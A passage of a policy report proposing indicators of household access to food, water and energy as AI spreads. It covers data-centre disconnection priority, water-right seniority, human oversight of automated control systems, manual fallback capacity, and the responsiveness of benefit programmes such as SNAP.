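- **Backup generators.** New sites of at least 75 megawatts that have backup for half or more of their demand may have to use it or reduce their consumption. The grid operator can order this once it has run out of nearly all the reserves it can buy.
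- **Paid reductions.** Large users of at least 75 megawatts can sell a promise to cut demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

The law requires disconnection equipment to be in place but leaves operators and regulators to decide whether data centres are cut off before homes. The rule for sites like Goodnight Wind is firmer. The commission required the two data centres behind the wind farm to give up 525.5 megawatts between them in an emergency, about twice what the turbines can produce, because either one could otherwise absorb the wind power that the other released. The developers had argued for a cut proportionate to the wind power they took from the grid. The commission also rejected the objection that sudden shutdowns damage servers, treating this as a risk the developers had accepted in exchange for a faster connection.

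PJM, the eastern grid operator that has failed to buy enough capacity for 2028, tried to set an explicit order for who is served first in a shortage. It proposed to let large users connect without matching new generation if they agreed to reduce their demand ahead of an emergency. On 9 October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the proposal, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The commission did approve a register of sites that use 50 megawatts or more (T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*). PJM therefore knows more about its largest customers but cannot require utilities to disconnect them before homes or hospitals.

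David Rosner, one of the federal commissioners, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators had to make that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Pennsylvania's utility commission has drafted an order under which new large users without secure supplies would be among the first to lose power, and utilities could not class them as critical. A final decision should come at the end of January, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania Utility Commission one step closer to increasing consumer protections*. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) describes a separate proposal from PJM to review requests from large users and new power stations together in a single one-year process. Studying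 supply and demand together could prevent some shortages, but somebody would still have to decide who loses power in the others.

### Seniority of water rights

In much of the western United States, the holder of the oldest water right is served first. Suppose a farm district has held a right to 60 units of a river since 1901, a city has held a right to 30 since 1975, and a data centre acquires a right to 20 in 2026. In a drought, the river carries only 80 units. The farms take their full 60, the city gets the remaining 20, which leaves its household supply a third short, and the data centre gets nothing.

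A newcomer can move up this order by buying an older right, which usually keeps its date when sold. If the data centre bought 20 units of the farms' 1901 right, it would be served in full before the city. The city would still get 20 units that year, but would find it harder to make up the shortage. Farmers will often leave a field unplanted for a season if a city pays them enough, but the owner of an expensive data centre would probably ask for far more to shut it down. Sales of senior rights to industrial users may therefore be an early sign of weaker household access to water.

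Some laws give homes less priority in a shortage than their wording suggests. Colorado's constitution gives domestic use preference when a stream runs short, but the state's courts have held that a city must still pay the holder of an older right before taking the water. A register of priority rules would have to record how courts apply each rule as well as its text.

### The share reserved for households

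A possible indicator is the share of each supply that the law reserves for household needs:

$$R = \frac{Q_h}{Q}$$

$Q_h$ is the quantity that suppliers must legally deliver to households before other users, and $Q$ is the total quantity available. The ratio $R = Q_h/Q$ has the same defect as the labour share, because it falls when the total grows even if households lose nothing. For example, $R$ halves if data centres pay for new power stations that double the supply and $Q_h$ stays the same. The ratio $Q_h/D$, where $D$ is the quantity households need, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the total supply.

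India and South Africa show that a small legal reserve can, on paper, protect people better than a large one. India's National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles roughly 800 million people to 5 kilograms of subsidised grain each a month. That is about 48 million tonnes a year, or some 15 per cent of the country's harvest of grain and pulses, but it provides only about a quarter of the calories each person needs. South Africa's water law sets aside enough for basic human needs before anyone else may draw on a river, in practice 25 litres per person per day. This is roughly 4 per cent of the water the country uses, yet it covers drinking, cooking and basic washing.

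The amount of supply reserved for households would miss some of the worst shortages as an indicator. Taps in many South African towns still run dry, mostly because pipes and pumps have failed. A low reserve would also often be a false alarm, because most places have more supply than demand and have never needed to reserve much, if anything, for households. A fall in the reserve, or a growing gap between the reserve and household need, would be more informative.

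Tracking priority rules gives early warning, because a legislature changes them in public, often years before the next severe drought or blackout, and the new text is available the same day. These changes are usually deliberate, whereas a movement in first estimates of GDP may be a measurement error. Private contracts are harder to find, and nobody currently compiles the rules, so the first edition would take lawyers and engineers a good deal of work. Changes would be easier to attribute to AI than with most indicators, since PJM's register and the Texas rules already identify many of the data centres.

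Data centre owners would probably manipulate the rule by having ordinary demand reclassified as critical. A data centre that runs hospital records or police systems has a fair claim to priority, and its owner has a strong incentive to extend that claim to the rest of the building. Regulators should therefore publish how much demand is on the protected list, as well as the rule for who qualifies.

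A regulator could also use the indicator to set a threshold for approving large new users. Before each approval, it would test whether the household reserve could meet households' needs in a shortage as severe as the worst on record. If it could not, the new user would have to provide its own supply or agree to be cut off first.

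## Who makes the operating decisions in food, water and energy supply

A rule that homes come before data centres protects people only if someone can carry it out. Grid operators had very little time to act during the Texas storm of February 2021. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, later said the grid had come within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of total collapse. Control over who gets electricity can pass to software no matter who owns the power stations.

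Four questions show who has decision control over a supply:

- **Who sets the goal?** Somebody tells the software what to aim for, such as the lowest cost, and which limits to respect, such as a minimum water pressure.
- **Who approves each action?** A person may have to agree before a pump starts or an order goes out, or the software may act alone.
- **Who can stop it in time?** A person has to notice a mistake, understand it and intervene before it does harm.
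- **Who could run the supply without the software?** This takes working manual equipment and enough staff who know how to use it.

Operators' power to refuse the software's decisions depends heavily on whether they can manage without it. If nobody at a waterworks can run the pumps by hand, switching off a faulty control system would cut off the town's water, so the manager will probably accept many bad decisions before doing it.

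### Approval without control

Suppose, as an invented example, that control software sends an operator 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, one every two minutes. She needs five minutes to check each one properly. In 480 minutes she can check 96 of them, or 40 per cent, and has to accept or reject the other 144 on trust. The share she can check, up to a maximum of 1, is

$$q = \frac{T}{nc}$$

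where $T$ is the length of the shift, $n$ is the number of recommendations and $c$ is the time each check takes.

Checking all 240 recommendations takes 20 hours, so three operators on the same shift could do it. But extra staff don't help if the software acts before an operator can finish checking. If it acts three minutes after making a recommendation unless somebody objects, an operator who needs five minutes to check it cannot reliably stop a mistake, even if she receives only one recommendation all day. The company could still truthfully report that a person supervised every action.

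Control room operators faced more alarms than they could handle long before AI. Engineers commonly treat one alarm every ten minutes as manageable for one operator. In 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion.

AI might lighten the operator's load. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an American national laboratory's AI tool for control-room alarms. If such a tool cut the 240 recommendations in the example to the 60 that mattered most, one operator could check all 60 in five hours, but she would depend on the tool to pick the right ones.

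### How the industries use AI

Much of the electricity system ran automatically before machine learning was used in it. In Texas, a conventional optimisation program calculates every five minutes how much each power station should produce and sends out the instructions. Nobody approves each instruction, but people wrote the rules and operators can intervene. Automatic dispatch alone is not a sign that AI has taken over.

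Grid operators use AI mainly for forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists tools that predict battery charge levels and power use by large flexible customers, and tools that flag odd market prices. When these tools support a decision, they make recommendations to human operators.

Verdict reported that Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, began forecasting demand with neural networks in October 2023 after five years of research. It has kept older models running alongside them so that staff can investigate large disagreements between the forecasts. Conventional software can fail too, and during a heatwave in May 2024 an operator had to step in because the oldest model wrongly predicted that demand would drop as usual. But the old models are still a useful check, which the utility will lose if it retires them once it trusts the new ones, as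 one observer expects.

Vendors and conference organisers make stronger claims than grid operators do. California's grid operator is testing a language model that helps staff handle requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes it as a prototype that still has to meet its performance targets. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which advertises a conference session, calls the Californian work an "industry-defining leap", but says earlier products were mostly chatbots and forecasts. The supplier, OATI, promotes AI in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* as a way to condense information for operators who have too little time to read it, and does not claim to replace people. Utility Dive reports concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions, along with an industry view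 that people will stay involved for now.

Battery operation is already more automated. Tesla says its Autobidder software trades the output of the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, submitting bids and controlling charging without a person approving each trade.

Water companies use machine learning to predict demand, find leaks and adjust equipment. At a treatment plant in Melbourne, operators enter the flow they want and software chooses the most efficient combination of pumps. Melbourne Water, which announced the system in 2020, expected it to cut the energy cost of pumping by about a fifth.

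Staff at a water treatment plant often have more time to correct a mistake than staff in a grid control room. In 2021, the setting for a treatment chemical in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped to about a hundred times its normal level. An operator noticed and immediately reversed the change, and officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach homes. Accounts still differ on whether an intruder or an employee caused the change.

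John Deere sells sprayers that use cameras to recognise weeds and spray them individually. The company says farmers used them on about five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of some herbicides by roughly half. The British supermarket chain Morrisons introduced automatic ordering in nearly 500 shops in 2017. Blue Yonder, which sells the software, claims it reduced gaps on the shelves by up to 30 per cent. John Deere and Blue Yonder both have an interest in reporting good results.

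These are the likely answers to the four questions for four of these uses:

| Use | Sets the goal | Approves each action | Can stop it in time | Could manage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts in Quebec | Grid managers | Operators, who decide how to use the forecast | Operators | Operators with older models |
| Pump selection in Melbourne | Operators | Nobody | Operators | Operators who choose pumps by hand |
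| Weed spraying | The farmer | Nobody | The driver, but not for a single spray | The farmer, by spraying the whole field |
| Supermarket orders | Managers | Nobody, for routine orders | Staff who spot an error before delivery | Staff who count stock, but slowly |

In three of the four cases, people no longer sign off on operating decisions but could still manage without the software. The loss of human sign-off alone is therefore weak evidence of danger.

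### Official advice

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is joint guidance published on 3 December 2025 by nine agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computer systems that control physical equipment.

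A plant is divided into levels, from sensors and valves up to office networks. Close to the equipment, companies typically use machine learning models that predict faults or detect anomalies. They mostly use language models in the office, for tasks such as planning work. But some modern controllers run small models that act as well as advise, by balancing loads or keeping equipment in a safe state.

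CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to software without AI, and having a way to run AI-enabled processes with older automation or by hand. They say buyers should ask vendors whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and should keep the ability to turn off its AI features.

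This advice is sensible and addresses all four questions, but it is voluntary. The agencies don't report how many plants follow it, and they set no minimum time for an operator to respond. They also argue for human involvement partly because AI is unreliable. If AI became more reliable than the operators, that argument would no longer hold, and companies would have a good commercial reason to drop the human approver. The case for keeping one would then depend on whether people could still take over in a failure.

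### Counting decisions and spending

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. It offers no data for either measure and does not define them.

The fraction of operating decisions made by AI depends almost entirely on what counts as a decision. If AI software adjusts a town's pumps 10,000 times a day and the water company's directors decide once in ten years to close a reservoir, AI makes nearly all the decisions by number, but closing the reservoir could matter more than all the adjustments together. Counting only major decisions solves this, but directors who sign whatever the software recommends would still be counted as the decision-makers. A better measure would be the share of a town's water or power that depends on actions nobody could stop in time. Engineers could estimate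 that share from response times, without judging who really made each decision.

Unsupervised AI spending could mean money that software commits without a person approving the individual purchase. A supermarket that reorders bread automatically may spend millions this way without any danger to its customers. The more useful figure is the most that software could spend before somebody stopped it:

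$$\text{exposure} = \text{spending rate} \times \text{time to stop it}$$

Software that can order $1 million of food an hour could place up to $3 million in mistaken orders if staff take three hours to notice a fault. A spending limit would cap that amount. Losses can be very large when software trades fast. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, although that software was conventional, not AI.

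Tests with AI agents have involved much smaller sums. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a snack shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose suppliers, ordered stock and set prices, sometimes below cost, and the shop lost money. The experiment shows that an AI system can place orders for food with little supervision. The loss is poor evidence of how current models would do, because models have improved since then.

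There is no public total for how much AI systems spend on food, water or energy without human supervision. Companies could compile one if they recorded AI purchases separately from human ones. CISA and its partners already recommend a similar separation to owners of industrial plants, who should log AI decisions under a different identity from those of people and other machines.

### What a low override rate means

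The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that staff reject or change. It is easy to calculate from control-room records and very hard to interpret, as two imaginary plants show:

| | Good software, attentive staff | Poor software, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Mistakes that staff catch | 9 | 9 |
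| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Mistakes that take effect | 1 | 91 |

The override rate is the same at both plants, although one lets through 91 times as many mistakes. A high override rate is not reassuring either. Reviews of hospital prescribing software have found that doctors override between half and nearly all of its safety alerts, often because the alerts are irrelevant to the patient.

Telling the two plants apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Airport security managers face the same problem, so they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the screeners find. A waterworks could insert wrong recommendations in a simulator, where missing one harms nobody. Staff would catch 90 per cent of the mistakes at the first plant and 9 per cent at the other. Operators may concentrate harder when they know they are in a simulator, so real performance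 could be worse. The override rate still takes little effort to track, and a change in it is a reason to investigate, particularly if it falls while the software stays the same.

### Two failures and the work people did by hand

On 23 December 2015, an attack on three Ukrainian electricity distributors cut off about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Staff went to the substations, switched them to manual control and reconnected the power. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that they restored all service in three to six hours. One of the companies had lost 30 substations and 80,000 customers, and reconnected everyone within about three and a half hours.

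Ukraine's grid companies had to operate manually for much longer than the blackout caused by the hack. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. It also notes that the weather was unusually mild and that hospitals had backup generators, so the case doesn't show how people would cope with a long failure in severe cold. SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore power to large areas manually.

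Manual work was a much poorer substitute at United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and many independent grocers. The company detected an intrusion on 5 June 2025 and shut down its whole network the next day, which stopped the systems it used for everything from taking orders to shipping them. A reporter soon found a Manhattan Whole Foods with no white bread, yogurt or ice cream on the usual shelves, according to Claims Journal (2025). In its public statements, UNFI (2025) described manual workarounds, said on 13 June that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving goods, and announced on 26 June that it had restored its core systems. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) reports that several grocers said service did not return to its earlier level until July.

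UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, according to DeLuca's *UNFI Sustains Up To $75M Loss From Cybersecurity Incident*. It normally sells about $87 million of goods a day, or roughly $1.7 billion over the 20 days between the shutdown and the restoration. If all the losses fell in that period, it still sold nearly four-fifths of the usual amount. That average combines a very bad first week with a partial recovery, and some of the later sales went through restored systems. Manual workarounds, spoilage and more expensive purchasing added about $20 million to its operating costs.

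The Ukrainian crews had to reconnect a limited number of switches, while UNFI's staff had to match thousands of products to thousands of orders every day. Paper and telephones can't easily replace software at that scale. But American shoppers could go to other shops, and nothing suggests that the outage caused widespread hunger. Those two weeks could have been much worse for a town with one wholesaler and no other shops nearby.

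AI did not run the Ukrainian substations or UNFI's warehouses. The two cases show what happens when people suddenly lose software they depend on, and the same could happen with an AI system. They are not evidence that AI makes such failures more likely.

### Measuring what people could run by hand

Inspectors could measure what share of households' needs a supplier can meet without its usual software, and for how many hours. Both figures should come from a drill, because a waterworks that claims it can run by hand indefinitely might find in a 24-hour test that it delivers only 70 per cent of what homes need. Inspectors should count stored water separately, since a full tank can supply a town for a day even if nobody knows how to refill it.

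A one-day drill doesn't show whether a plant has enough people to sustain manual operation. Suppose manual operation needs four people on each 12-hour shift, or 56 person-shifts a week. If each qualified worker can manage five shifts a week in an emergency, 12 workers can cover 60 shifts, but 11 can cover only 55. Cutting the qualified staff from 24 to 12 would make no difference in normal times, but the plant couldn't sustain manual operation if one of the 12 fell ill.

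The number of qualified staff could give years of warning, because managers can foresee retirements and training takes a long time. A fall in that number would be weak evidence that AI was the cause, however. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that about a third of the country's water operators could retire within ten years, for reasons unrelated to AI. Certified staff may also lack recent practice, so regulators would need to count only people who have taken part in a drill. The drills would need to be unannounced to prevent companies from improving their results by choosing a quiet day and their best crew.

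### Do people lose the skill?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators lose the practice that maintains their skills when routine work is automated, but must still take control in abnormal conditions, when they need more skill than usual.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying was mostly intact, even though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If plant operators are similar, they may still be able to operate equipment by hand but struggle to diagnose a fault and decide which valve to turn.

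Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. That is a large fall for experienced doctors over a few months, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

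Neither pilots nor doctors are a close match for waterworks operators. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators because regulators require it, and the doctors still did the examinations themselves. Operators at a small automated plant might go for years without practice and lose more skill than either group. But a simple pump may be much easier to relearn than an aeroplane. CISA and its partners warn that staff may lose manual skills but give no measurements. Studies of waterworks and food warehouses would be far more useful than further comparisons with other professions.

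Skill can also disappear because nobody learns it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies and workers stop investing in training once they expect AI to take over a task. The number of trainees might therefore fall before the number of qualified staff, and well before anyone fails a drill. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) estimates that, without countermeasures, institutions will be unable to recover their lost capacity after 15 to 20 years. That estimate comes from a simulation that uses Sahoo's own equations, so it shouldn't guide planning.

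### What manual capacity costs

Automation also keeps people supplied. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 on switches that detect a fault on a power line and reroute electricity around it. They cut the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45 per cent, and total minutes without power by up to 51 per cent. Fully automatic switching typically did better than switching that needed an operator's approval. This was conventional automation rather than AI, but it shows that requiring human approval can make supply less reliable.

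Keeping a crew who can take over is a different expense. If a waterworks for 100,000 people pays 12 extra workers $100,000 each, including training, the cost is $12 per resident per year. The crew would pay for itself if it prevented one failure every 25 years that would have done $300 of harm to each resident. It is debatable whether such a failure is that likely. A company that has to cut costs this year will probably decide that it isn't, because its accounts show the wages but not the prevented failure.

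When decisions must be made within seconds, it is usually better to let software act without approval and instead pay for people who can run the supply if the software fails. For some tasks, such as balancing a grid from second to second, no crew is fast enough, so the fallback has to be simpler automation that engineers understand and test.

Several plants could save money by sharing a crew to handle failures. This works if one plant fails at a time, but plants that use the same software may all fail together. An outage at the software supplier Blue Yonder in November 2024 disrupted both Morrisons' fresh food deliveries and Starbucks' staff scheduling. Before approving a shared crew, a regulator would need to know which plants depend on the same supplier.

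## Whether public provision responds to need

Even if farms, waterworks and power stations keep running, a family that has lost its wages and owns little can't get food, water or electricity unless somebody else pays. In rich countries, the government usually does. Its current spending on poor people doesn't show whether it would spend enough if AI made many more people poor.

### A definition and a simple equation

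Responsiveness means how much, how fast and for whom support rises with need, and even a generous programme can be unresponsive. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 poor families. The northern region divides a fixed budget of 500,000 a month equally among them, so each family gets 500. The southern region pays 400 a month to every family that qualifies. If the number of poor families doubles, northern families get 250 each, while southern families still get 400. The north paid more per family at first, but its total spending did not rise with need.

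Economists estimate responsiveness by comparing places where need changed by different amounts:

$$B_{it} = a_i + d_t + \beta N_{i,t-k} + e_{it}$$

$B_{it}$ is public support per resident in place $i$ and month $t$, and $N_{i,t-k}$ is how far monthly wages per resident had fallen there $k$ months earlier. The term $a_i$ captures lasting differences between places, $d_t$ captures changes that affect every place at once, and $e_{it}$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra support for each dollar of lost wages. If $\beta$ is 0.3 after three months, a town that loses $1 million a month in wages gets about $300,000 a month more in support three months later. Repeating the estimate for other values of $k$ shows how long the support takes to arrive. The number of families receiving support has to be measured separately, since $300,000 could mean $1,000 each for 300 families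 or $300 each for 1,000.

This estimate leaves out the effect of emergency laws that cover a whole country. If a parliament doubles benefits everywhere, support rises in every town in the same month, and the increase shows up in $d_t$. So $\beta$ measures how existing rules and offices respond when one place gets into trouble.

### Newspapers and elections in Indian states

Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, investigated why some Indian state governments responded more than others to droughts and floods. They followed 16 large states from 1958 to 1992. They measured need by food grain output per person and by flood damage to crops. They measured support by the grain that each state distributed through public ration shops and by its spending on disaster relief. Their equation lets the response vary with conditions in the state, such as newspaper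 circulation:

$$g_{st} = \alpha_s + \beta_t + \gamma x_{st} + \theta z_{st} + \phi\,(x_{st} \times z_{st}) + u_{st}$$

Here $g$ is support in state $s$ and year $t$, $x$ is the size of the shock, and $z$ is newspaper circulation per person. $\theta$ shows whether states provide more support in ordinary years when circulation is higher, and $\phi$ shows whether they respond more to a shock of a given size when circulation is higher.

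In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10 per cent fall in food production went with a 1 per cent rise in public food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was about 2.3 per cent. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for the result, while those in English and Hindi made little difference. States also provided more where turnout was higher and parties competed more closely, and they distributed more food in election years and the years just before them. Richer states were not clearly more responsive.

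The response was small compared with the lost food, even in the states with many newspaper readers. Suppose a state harvests 10 million tonnes of grain and distributes 1 million. If the harvest falls by a tenth, the state loses 1 million tonnes, and a 2.3 per cent rise in distribution replaces 23,000 tonnes. Private trade and relief work would replace more, and extra grain helps most if it goes to the neediest families. But a government's response can be statistically detectable and still leave most of the need unmet.

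Besley and Burgess also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more relief spending. Those effects look too large for newspapers to have caused alone, and people who can read may also be better at organising and at claiming what the law promises them. To address this, Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership to predict circulation, and the result held. This strengthens the evidence that newspapers matter, but politics can also influence who owns them.

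### Sen on democracy and famine

The Indian results fit Amartya Sen's broader claim, in *Insurance Against Famine* (1998), that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are fairly easy to prevent because they usually threaten a small part of the population, and a government can give those people paid work or food. Rulers who face elections and critical newspapers have a strong reason to do so.

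Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, offers the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample to the claim that democracies prevent famine. India was a democracy when drought ruined Bihar's harvests in 1966, and the authorities declared a famine there the following year. Malawi had held competitive elections for eight years when people starved there in 2002, after officials sold nearly all of the national grain reserve. In Niger in 2005, an elected president said his people looked well fed while aid agencies were treating thousands of malnourished children.

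Whether these cases refute Sen depends on what counts as a "substantial" famine and a functioning democracy. All three killed far fewer people than the Bengal famine, though nobody has reliable death tolls. Elections and a free press probably make mass starvation much less likely, but they do not guarantee that help will come in time.

Democracies have done much worse against chronic hunger than against famine. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference killed more people every eight years than China's famine of 1958 to 1961, perhaps the deadliest in history. India's national health survey of 2019 to 2021 still found that 35.5 per cent of children under five were too short for their age, a sign of long-term undernutrition. Children who are slightly underfed for years don't make headlines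 the way a famine does. If AI reduces incomes slowly, the hardship might look more like chronic hunger than like a drought, and estimates based on sudden shocks would overstate how well a government would respond.

### How American benefits respond to unemployment

Unemployment insurance and food stamps grow without a new law when people lose their jobs, because anyone who qualifies can claim. Using data from counties with about 85 per cent of the American population, Ganong and Liebman (2017) estimated in *The Decline, Rebound, and Further Rise in SNAP Enrollment* that a lasting rise of one percentage point in unemployment increased food stamp enrolment by 15 per cent. In a county with 10,000 recipients, a lasting rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 per cent would add about 3,200.

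County unemployment figures are rough, so Ganong and Liebman predicted job losses from national trends in each county's industries. The same method could track the effects of AI. If a tenth of a county's jobs are in call centres and call-centre employment falls by a fifth nationally, the predicted loss is 2 per cent of the county's jobs. Based on their data, that would raise unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points and food stamp enrolment by about 5 per cent. If enrolment rose by much less in many such counties, that would be a warning that public provision was not responding to need.

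Since the 1996 welfare reform, US states have received a fixed federal grant for cash welfare for poor families with children, and inflation has roughly halved its value. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Bitler and Hoynes, 2016) uses differences between states from 1980 to 2012 to estimate how each programme responded to unemployment. Cash welfare did not respond in the recession that began in 2007, and extreme poverty, meaning an income below half the poverty line, was more sensitive to unemployment than in earlier recessions. In a summary for EconoFact, Bitler blames the fixed grant. Food stamps and unemployment insurance gave at least as much protection as before. *Is This Time Different* finds that these two programmes responded even more strongly in the pandemic, while cash welfare responded less.

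Much of the help in both crises depended on Congress. Most states normally pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and existing law adds 13 or 20 weeks where unemployment is high. Congress raised the maximum to 99 weeks after 2008, and in 2020 it added $600 a week to benefits and extended them to the self-employed. These laws show that an elected government can respond generously to a sudden disaster that affects most voters, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a slow loss of work in a few occupations.

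Usually, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. Eligibility depends on past earnings, so a graduate who can't find a first job gets nothing. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of beginners, as the payroll study of young workers suggests, unemployment insurance might barely respond.

The share of eligible people who receive a benefit can also change sharply. In an earlier version of their study, Ganong and Liebman found that food stamps reached 75 per cent of eligible people in 1994, 54 per cent in 2001, 69 per cent in 2007 and 87 per cent in 2011. The fall came during welfare reform, and the recovery followed changes such as telephone interviews and less frequent income checks. Paperwork can therefore greatly reduce the protection a programme provides, even if the benefit isn't cut. The Department of Agriculture's estimate for 2022 was 88 per cent, but such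 estimates take more than two years to appear.

Processing times are available sooner. States have 30 days to decide on a food stamp application, or seven for the poorest households. The federal standard for unemployment insurance is that at least 87 per cent of first payments go out within two or three weeks, depending on the state. In the summer of 2020, little more than half did. A family with two weeks of savings would have run out of money waiting for a late payment.

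Benefits can also lose value against food prices. The government sets the maximum food stamp benefit each October using the price of a basket of groceries in June, so by the following September the benefit is based on 15-month-old prices. In June 2022 the basket for a family of four cost about $939, but the normal maximum stayed at $835 until October. That covered 89 per cent of the basket, though pandemic supplements filled most of the gap in many states.

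### The fall in food stamps since July 2025

The *SNAP Tracker* from CBPP, a think tank that opposes recent cuts to benefits, estimates that food stamp enrolment fell by 5.7 million people, or nearly 14 per cent, between July 2025 and August 2026. At Ganong and Liebman's rate, unemployment would have had to fall by about a percentage point to explain that. In Arizona, enrolment fell by 43 per cent up to October 2026. An improving economy can't explain that drop, because by the same calculation the state's unemployment rate would have had to fall by four points, and it was only about 4 per cent to begin with.

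The July 2025 law explains much of the decline in SNAP participation. It extended work requirements to people up to 65 and to parents whose children are all 14 or older. From October 2027, it also makes most states pay between 5 and 15 per cent of benefits if they make too many payment errors. Axios' *Food banks confront growing SNAP gap* (2026) reports that only nine states had error rates below 6 per cent, the level at which a state avoids the charge. Other states therefore have a strong reason to check claims more often, even if that delays payments to people who qualify. Children make up 42 per cent of the decline in the 29 states with data, although work requirements don't apply to them. CBPP's *Congress Should Stanch SNAP Participation Losses, Which Exceed CBO's Estimates* reports that by March 2026 participation was already 4.7 million below the previous year's average, compared with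 the fall of about 3 million that the Congressional Budget Office had predicted.

Officials give other reasons for the fall in enrolment. Agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins credits action against fraud and a better economy, The Washington Stand reports. A Texas official told The Texas Tribune that the state's numbers were part of normal fluctuations, although unemployment there had not fallen. CBPP itself acknowledges that enrolment was falling before the law passed. The figures can also be revised heavily. According to FRAC's *SNAP Participation Dashboard*, the Department of Agriculture cut its July 2025 count for Georgia by 413,423 in September 2026, three times the fall in Georgia's own figures over the eleven months after July 2025.

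Most of this decline is a cut in the level of support, but the law probably also makes food stamps less responsive to local crises. Adults who don't meet the work requirement can normally get food stamps for only three months in three years. States could previously lift that limit in areas where unemployment was at least a fifth above the national average. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, an area now qualifies only if its unemployment rate is above 10 per cent. A county at 8 per cent when the national rate is 5 per cent would have qualified before but no longer does. No Kid Hungry (2026), a campaign against child hunger, warns that this will make local shocks worse for families.

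In a recession, states will also owe more just as their tax revenue falls. If unemployment rises by three percentage points, enrolment should grow by about half, and so would a state's share of the bill. This weakness is visible in the text of the law before any recession begins. About 11 per cent of states that answered a survey said they might leave the programme because of the new costs, according to CBPP (2026).

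### Whose opinions policy follows

Governments may also respond to what voters want, regardless of measured need. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. Support from people on middle incomes seemed to matter when considered alone, but its effect almost disappeared once they accounted for the views of high earners and interest groups. Proposals passed about 45 per cent of the time when 80 per cent of high earners supported them, compared with 18 per cent of the time when 20 per cent did.

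Bashir (2015) objected that the statistical model explains very little of what governments do and could miss a strong influence by ordinary citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and high-income people agreed on about 90 per cent of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and middle-income people 47 per cent. The poor did much worse, since proposals that only they supported passed about 19 per cent of the time.

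These replies make it hard to claim that the rich decide everything, but they are less reassuring about a future without wages. Middle-income Americans have often got the policies they want while wanting the same things as richer people. If AI pushed them into need while high earners lived on their shares, the two groups would probably disagree more often about taxes and benefits. Records from 1981 to 2002 can't show which group would get its way then. A widening gap between the two groups' answers to survey questions about benefits would be an inexpensive early sign that their agreement was ending.

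### Automated eligibility decisions

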